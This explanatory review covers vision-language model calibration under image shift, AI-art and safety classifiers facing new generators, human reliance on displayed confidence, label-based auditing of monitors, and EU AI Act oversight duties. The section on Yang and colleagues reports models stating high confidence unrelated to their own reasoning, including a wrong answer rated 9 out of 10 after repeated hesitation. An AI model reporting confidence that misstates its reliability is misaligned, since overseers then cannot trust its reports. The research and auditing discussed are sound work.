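*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Two models with about two billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose among four dishes for each of 100 food photographs. They did this for the original photographs and for versions damaged by JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation or reduced resolution, each at three levels of severity. The two models gave 3,800 answers across these 19 conditions.

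In a pilot with three prompts and five photographs, only one of SmolVLM's 15 replies contained a usable confidence number. Qwen2-VL did give numbers, but they averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have encouraged this. The table shows how well each score separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Photographs | Errors in 100 answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
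|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 49% | 92% |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 57% | 96% |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 50% | 95% |
| Strong glare | 13 | 69% | 91% |
| Severe low light | 78 | 68% | 62% |

Ferdous calls the difference between the two scores statistically robust in four conditions, including the undamaged photographs. But Qwen2-VL made only one error in each, so each AUROC depends on where a single wrong answer ranks. The confidence intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, so they can't show how the AUROC would change if the model had made a different error. The results for motion blur and low resolution are better evidence, because the model made seven and eight errors there and the intervals for the two scores still don't overlap.

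Token probability lost its advantage in severe low light, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance. Average stated confidence fell by 3 points and average token probability by 6. SmolVLM's token probability fell by 10 points while its accuracy fell by 55, and its AUROC was 54%. A 10-point fall might have triggered an alarm, but nobody could have inferred from it that more than half of the answers were now wrong.

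Temperature scaling made this failure worse. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence of about 0.9 was slightly too low for the undamaged photographs, so the fitted temperature raised it. This cut the ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased the ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

These results are not evidence about style, because a very dark photograph has lost information that a person would also need, whereas a person can easily recognise a pizza in a clean line drawing. The study does show that stated confidence can stay the same while accuracy falls sharply, which is reason enough to test it before relying on it for art.

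### Training a model to state better numbers

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to write two confidences, one for what they see and one for their reasoning. The model describes the image, reasons about the question, answers, and then gives each part a score from 0 to 10. With the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean,

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}},$$

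which stays close to the lower score. A visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 give 0.45.

Reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems rewards right answers and subtracts the squared difference between $\Phi$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is $q$, the average penalty is

$$q(1-\Phi)^2 + (1-q)\Phi^2,$$

and this is smallest at $\Phi = q$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

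Visual confidence has no such outcome to learn from, because nobody labelled the descriptions as right or wrong. The researchers used a substitute,

$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \log H.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the token probabilities in the description change when 80% of the image is hidden, and $H$ is their average entropy. A description scores highly if it depends on the image and its token probabilities have low entropy. This score is sensible for most photographs, but the description "elephant" might score highly for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, since the skin is in the image. Xiao and colleagues did not test such images.

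On 13 sets of mostly mathematical problems, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.401 to 0.071 for one with 8 billion. Part of the drop comes from better accuracy. The smaller model went from 51.6% to 72.7% correct, and an overconfident model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower ECE even if its confidence doesn't change. The strongest rival method is a fairer comparison because its accuracy was similar, at 70.4%. Its ECE was 0.167.

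Xiao and colleagues also made one set of problems unanswerable by removing the images. The untrained model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, while the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22, so the trained model's confidence clearly depends on whether there is an image.

### Does the number reflect the reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated confidence mostly doesn't depend on what the model has just written. This was true both of the original models and after VL-Calibration.

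One experiment replaced the model's description of the image with another. In the 4-billion-parameter model, confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases before training and in 82% to 90% after it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacements were meant to fit the image and lead to the same answer, so there was little reason for confidence to change.

Two other experiments are more informative. In one, the researchers hid all the reasoning text from the step that produces the number but left the answer visible. In the other, they inserted a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer. The table shows these results alongside the gains from training. GQA and MM-Vet test a broader range of questions about images.

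| | 4 billion, before | 4 billion, after | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten reasoning tests | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC, ten reasoning tests | 53.7% | 76.4% | 56.1% | 76.8% |
| Confidence gained when reasoning is visible | 4.3 points | −1.2 points | 7.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Confidence lost when an error is inserted | 5.9 points | 5.3 points | 8.4 points | 6.5 points |
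| ECE, GQA | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.246 |
| AUROC, GQA | 62.4% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| AUROC, MM-Vet | 69.5% | 70.7% | 62.9% | 62.7% |

After training, hiding the reasoning made the models slightly more confident on average, though the difference for the smaller model could be due to chance. The inserted errors were sometimes hard to spot, and another model identified the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of pairs. Even so, a 5 or 6 point drop in confidence is small for a response that contains a definite mistake.

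Yang and colleagues also looked at places where the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", and found that confidence did not consistently fall afterwards. A recheck can confirm an answer, so confidence needn't always fall. But in the example they show, the model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and wrote that its confidence was 9 out of 10.

Despite these results, a model's stated confidence can still be useful for referral if its wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than its right ones, even if the model ignores its own explanation and judges the answer directly from the image and the question. On the ten reasoning tests, this ranking improved a great deal. But an overseer shouldn't treat high confidence as evidence that the explanation is sound.

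On GQA and MM-Vet, in the last rows of the table, training barely changed AUROC, and the smaller model's ECE rose on both. This is the bigger problem for anyone working with art, because naming the objects in a painting is probably more like these tests than like solving a geometry problem, so the gains may not carry over.

### Is it the style that causes the errors?

Low confidence on a painting would be appropriate if the painting's style caused mistakes. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models with 2,720 questions about 150 paintings crowded with people and events. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 69.5% correctly. The researchers argue that the difficulty comes from the crowded content, not the style.

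Their strongest evidence is that accuracy varies widely with the type of question. On the same set of paintings, o3 answered 94.7% of questions about the overall scene correctly, such as whether it is day or night, but only 36.7% of counting questions. They also plotted accuracy per painting for three models and found no cluster of paintings near zero, although they would expect one if the style were preventing the models from understanding the paintings.

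This rules out the possibility that style makes the paintings unreadable, but not a smaller effect, because a loss of 10 points on every painting wouldn't create a cluster near zero. Brushwork could also blur a distant figure enough to cause a miscount while leaving it obvious that the scene is in daylight. Separating the two explanations would require photographs of equally crowded scenes with the same kinds of question, and *VisualOverload* has none.

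Han and colleagues used an image generator to change the style directly. GPT-4V's accuracy on household objects was 75.5% on the generated images, compared with 88.9% on a sample of the originals, but on PACS its accuracy was slightly higher for the generated images. These results don't settle how style alone affects accuracy, because the generator may also have altered some of the objects, and nearly a third of the requests for the household images failed.

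*VisualOverload* contains something close to an agreement score, although it did not measure confidence. Every yes/no question has an opposite, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?". If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. On average, models answered 83.3% of these pairs consistently for scene questions and 60.6% for reasoning questions.

On scene questions, the published accuracies show that the 37 models got both answers right in about 78% of pairs on average, so about 22% of pairs contained an error. In about 17% of pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so asking the opposite question would have exposed roughly three quarters of the faulty pairs without any labels or access to probabilities. In the other faulty pairs, the answers were consistent but wrong. The check also works only for questions that have a clear opposite.

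## Do the findings on art carry over to deployed systems, and what should a monitor add?

The pattern seen on art carries over to deployed systems better than the numbers do. When a system's accuracy drops on a new kind of input, a confidence threshold set on the old inputs can let through far more mistakes. Detectors of AI-made art have recently failed this way. People who see a system's confidence seldom correct for such a failure unless someone tells them the right answers. A monitor therefore needs labels for a random sample of the system's answers, including the confident ones.

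### How far the comparison holds

Few deployed classifiers have to recognise drawings of objects such as goldfish, but the inputs to many of them change in ways that resemble a change of style. For example, a laboratory may stain its tissue samples differently, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or the public may start using a new image generator.

The findings on art may generalise because two causes of the problem are not specific to art. Softmax confidence does not measure how familiar an image is, and a fixed threshold tends to let through more mistakes when accuracy drops.

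The findings on art may not fully carry over to deployed systems, though. Art is a severe shift, whereas a new scanner might lower accuracy by only a few points, which would do less harm but be harder to notice. Results about particular methods may not transfer either. The architectures that were best calibrated on ImageNet were not the best calibrated on medical images, and one distance-based correction helped on mammograms but sometimes made calibration worse on tissue images. Real shifts also seldom happen one at a time. A new hospital has different patients as well as a different stain, so the frequency of each disease changes too.

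In some applications, people also choose the shift to fool the model, which artists don't do when they paint a cat. For example, someone who wants to pass off an AI image as human work can pick a generator whose images the detector misses.

### Detectors of AI-made art facing a new generator

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, built five detectors from pretrained networks, training only a final layer on each to separate human art from the output of two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They chose each detector's threshold on held-out images of the same kinds and kept it fixed. A website would also have to set its threshold using images from existing generators, because it has no labelled images from generators that don't exist yet.

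The test used 10,000 human artworks in ten styles. Software wrote a description of each, and a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, made one picture from each description, so the human and AI images had similar subjects and styles.

| Detector | AI images missed, old generators | AI images missed, new generator | Human art flagged, new test | AUROC, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% | 96.6% |
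| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 44.4% | 2.7% | 92.6% |
| EfficientNet | 5.2% | 52.6% | 4.3% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 53.8% | 3.7% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 58.1% | 8.2% | 79.6% |

The CLIP detector still ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 96.6%, but the AI images' scores had dropped, and many now fell below the threshold. At that threshold, the detector correctly classified about 78% of an even mix of human and AI images. If the scores in both groups roughly followed normal curves, a better threshold would have raised this to about 90%. Finding that threshold would have required labelled images from the new generator.

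Counting flagged images would give only an ambiguous warning. On an even mix of human and AI art, the CLIP detector would flag about 50% of images if the AI art came from the old generators and 28% if it came from the new one. A website would see the same drop if its users uploaded less AI art.

The failure also depended on the artistic style. On average, the five detectors caught 34% of new AI images in Realism and 76% in ukiyo-e, the Japanese style known for flat colours and bold outlines. This would have been hard to predict from tests on the old generators, where the CLIP detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on human and AI images) was above 99% for every style. With the new generator, it fell to 71% for Art Nouveau and 84% for Surrealism.

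### Safety classifiers on AI-generated pictures

Websites use image-safety classifiers to find sexual, violent or hateful pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on about 10,000 images, some collected from the web and some made by AI. The table shows their F1 scores for sexual content. F1 combines the share of unsafe images a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

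| Classifier | Known training images | Web images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | not listed | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4V | not listed | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two classifiers trained on real images did worse on AI-made ones, while the one trained on AI-made images did better on them. So AI-made images are not harder for every classifier, and the training data probably explains much of the difference.

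Qu and colleagues noticed that many unsafe AI images that classifiers passed as safe had an artistic style. To test the effect of style, they used an image generator to turn real photographs into oil paintings at six strengths. Three classifiers trained on real images generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger, but the experiment didn't measure their confidence. Only 17 photographs remained after the researchers removed those whose content the repainting had changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but can't give a reliable error rate.

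Safety classification also differs from the art tests in that style may change the correct answer. A painted cat is still a cat, whereas a painted nude may or may not be unsafe, depending on a website's rules. Qu and colleagues call this an open question, and they judged content regardless of style. Even with written definitions, their annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor therefore has to settle the rules before measuring such a system's accuracy.

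### An 85.7% score for a Caravaggio

In 2025, an AI attribution service gave the Badminton House version of *The Lute Player* a score of 85.7% in favour of Caravaggio. Scholars dispute who painted it. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you* explains why the score isn't an 85.7% probability that Caravaggio painted the work.

The score measures how strongly the picture resembles one category in the training data compared with the others. A skilled copy or a workshop painting may belong to none of those categories. The training labels come from earlier human attributions, some of which scholars may later revise, and different comparison paintings could produce a different score. Even if the training labels were perfect, the service would have to show that its scores are calibrated on disputed works, and nobody has certain labels for those.

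The claims in the original research are narrower. According to Navigating.art, a team led by the physicist Richard Taylor trained a classifier on images of 588 paintings, and it separated accepted Jackson Pollocks from other works with 98.9% accuracy. The team calls a single painting's result a "Pollock Matching Factor", which describes a visual match, not the probability that Pollock painted the work.

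The difference matters because most submitted paintings may not be genuine Pollocks. Suppose the classifier is 98.9% accurate on both genuine and other works, and 100 of 10,000 submitted paintings are genuine. It would match about 99 of the genuine paintings and 109 of the others, so a match would have only a 48% chance of being genuine. Good forgeries would lower that chance further if they are harder to detect than the comparison works in the study.

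A group led by Hassan Ugail developed a classifier using 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 paintings by other artists, and reported 98% accuracy. Even if the group had tested it on all 98 paintings and found two errors, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99%. The group then applied it to the *Madonna della Rosa*, where scholars debate how much Raphael's workshop contributed. Most of the painting matched Raphael, but Joseph's face did not. The researchers treat such results as evidence to weigh alongside a painting's ownership history, materials and condition.

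### How people use a displayed confidence

Even well-calibrated confidence may not improve people's decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, as they should. But their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the confidence. The participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so they had little to add when its confidence was low. Referring uncertain cases to people may work better for drawings, because people recognise many drawings that networks get wrong.

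Few people notice when a model's confidence is too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw confidence that averaged 80%, and only 26% of them recognised that it was too high. The first group adopted wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a group that saw calibrated confidence. The AI raised the first group's accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated group. Confidence that was 10 points too high was enough to cause this, and several ImageNet networks have more than twice that calibration error on art.

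In a second experiment, the researchers told participants in advance that the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Now 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants adopted wrong suggestions only 32% of the time. But they also adopted fewer correct ones, so the AI still raised their accuracy by only 8.0 points.

People can learn to discount an overconfident system if they keep being told whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, as they in effect learned to require higher confidence before judging an answer right. They could do this because the AI's confidence still separated right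 answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which a model's confidence doesn't do on art. When the researchers reversed the scores so that high confidence signalled a mistake, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

Few reviewers of a deployed system learn the correct answer after every case, and without that feedback they may learn nothing from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people used chat assistants that argued for an answer to a reasoning question. With feedback after each question, people came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. These assistants argued in words, so the result may not hold when people see only a percentage.

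A reviewer who often overrules the AI may be rejecting mostly correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. AI can also make people reluctant to leave a question open. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement.

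People may also become more confident in themselves when an AI appears confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which this effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), on the same effect, cautions that it may not hold for high-risk or specialised decisions.

### Do experts do better?

Medical experience helps readers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI findings affected nine readers of brain scans.

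| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Same, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Same, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

A correct reading doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees saw wrong AI estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

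These experiments tested the influence of AI answers, not of confidence scores. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists each examined 115 throat biopsies with and without an AI that displayed both its answer and its confidence score. The AI raised their accuracy on invasive cancer from 90.2% to 92.7%. But in 19 readings, the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer. Those readings came from six biopsies, and the AI's confidence was low on all six. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI.

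In this case the AI's confidence score was appropriately low, but less experienced pathologists did not act on it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low confidence. A stricter option is to hide the AI's answer until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis. Neither would help when the AI is wrong with high confidence. The AI also mistook three precancerous samples for cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

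Some reviewers correct an AI's mistakes more often than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

### A monitor that does not rest on confidence alone

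The easiest part of a monitor to add is a test for change such as KS(conf), because it needs no labels. An overseer could also run the test on the largest raw logit to detect changes that don't show up in confidence.

Measuring how many answers are wrong requires a labelled audit that includes answers nobody would otherwise check. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 sketches, the system accepts 250 answers, 70 of them wrong, and refers the other 750 to people. The reviewers will find 630 mistakes among the referred answers and may conclude that the threshold works well, but they will never see the 70 mistakes that the system acts on. The audit should therefore sample accepted answers at random, including those with 99% confidence.

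If the true accuracy is $a$ and the auditor labels $n$ random answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

| True accuracy | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 points | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 5.9 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, and an accuracy near 50% takes the most labels to estimate. The margin doesn't depend on how many images the system handles, as long as the audit covers only a small fraction of them.

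In the sketch example, 28% of accepted answers are wrong, and labeling 100 accepted answers would estimate this rate to within about 9 points. People already label every referred sketch, so uncertainty about overall accuracy comes only from the accepted quarter. The same 100 labels would give overall accuracy to within about 2 points.

Detecting a serious failure takes far fewer labels than measuring it. Suppose the error rate among accepted answers was 4% on photographs, and the overseer raises an alarm if 3 or more of 20 audited answers are wrong. About 4% of audits would raise a false alarm if the error rate were still 4%, and about 95% would raise an alarm if it had risen to 28%.

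A random audit can miss a rare style. If 1% of incoming images are sketches, a random sample of 400 will include only about four. The overseer should sort images by style or source, perhaps with a separate classifier, and then sample from each group. With ten equally common styles, labeling 100 images from each would measure accuracy to within about 10 percentage points per style and 3 overall.

The overseer can use the same labels to check whether the threshold works for each style, by measuring the error rate among accepted answers and the share of right answers that the system refers needlessly. If the overseer also uses the labels to choose a new threshold, they should test it on a fresh set of labelled images, because a threshold looks better on the images used to choose it. The results for AI-art detectors suggest checking each new generator as well as each artistic style.

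Auditors should label images without seeing the system's answer or confidence, since either could sway them. For some tasks, such as detecting AI-made images, auditors can't label reliably by eye. Thakur and colleagues note that people misclassify many AI-made images, and that expert artists tend to suspect unusual human works of being AI-made. Labels for auditing a detector would have to come from records of how each picture was made.

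### What the EU's AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market, and some on deployers, the organisations that use it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum figure. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 also requires them to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For a tissue classifier, these would plausibly include a different stain or scanner.

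Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Displaying the model's confidence could help with these duties, but the experiments on reliance suggest that it would not fulfil them by itself.

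Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, assign oversight to competent people and inform the provider of risks. The Act doesn't require random labelled audits, but a provider could hardly use confidence scores alone, without labels, to show that a system is still accurate.

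These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as certain systems for hiring, policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

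Attribution services and ordinary detectors of AI-made art are not on the list of high-risk uses, but a detector could count as high-risk if police used it to judge whether evidence is reliable.
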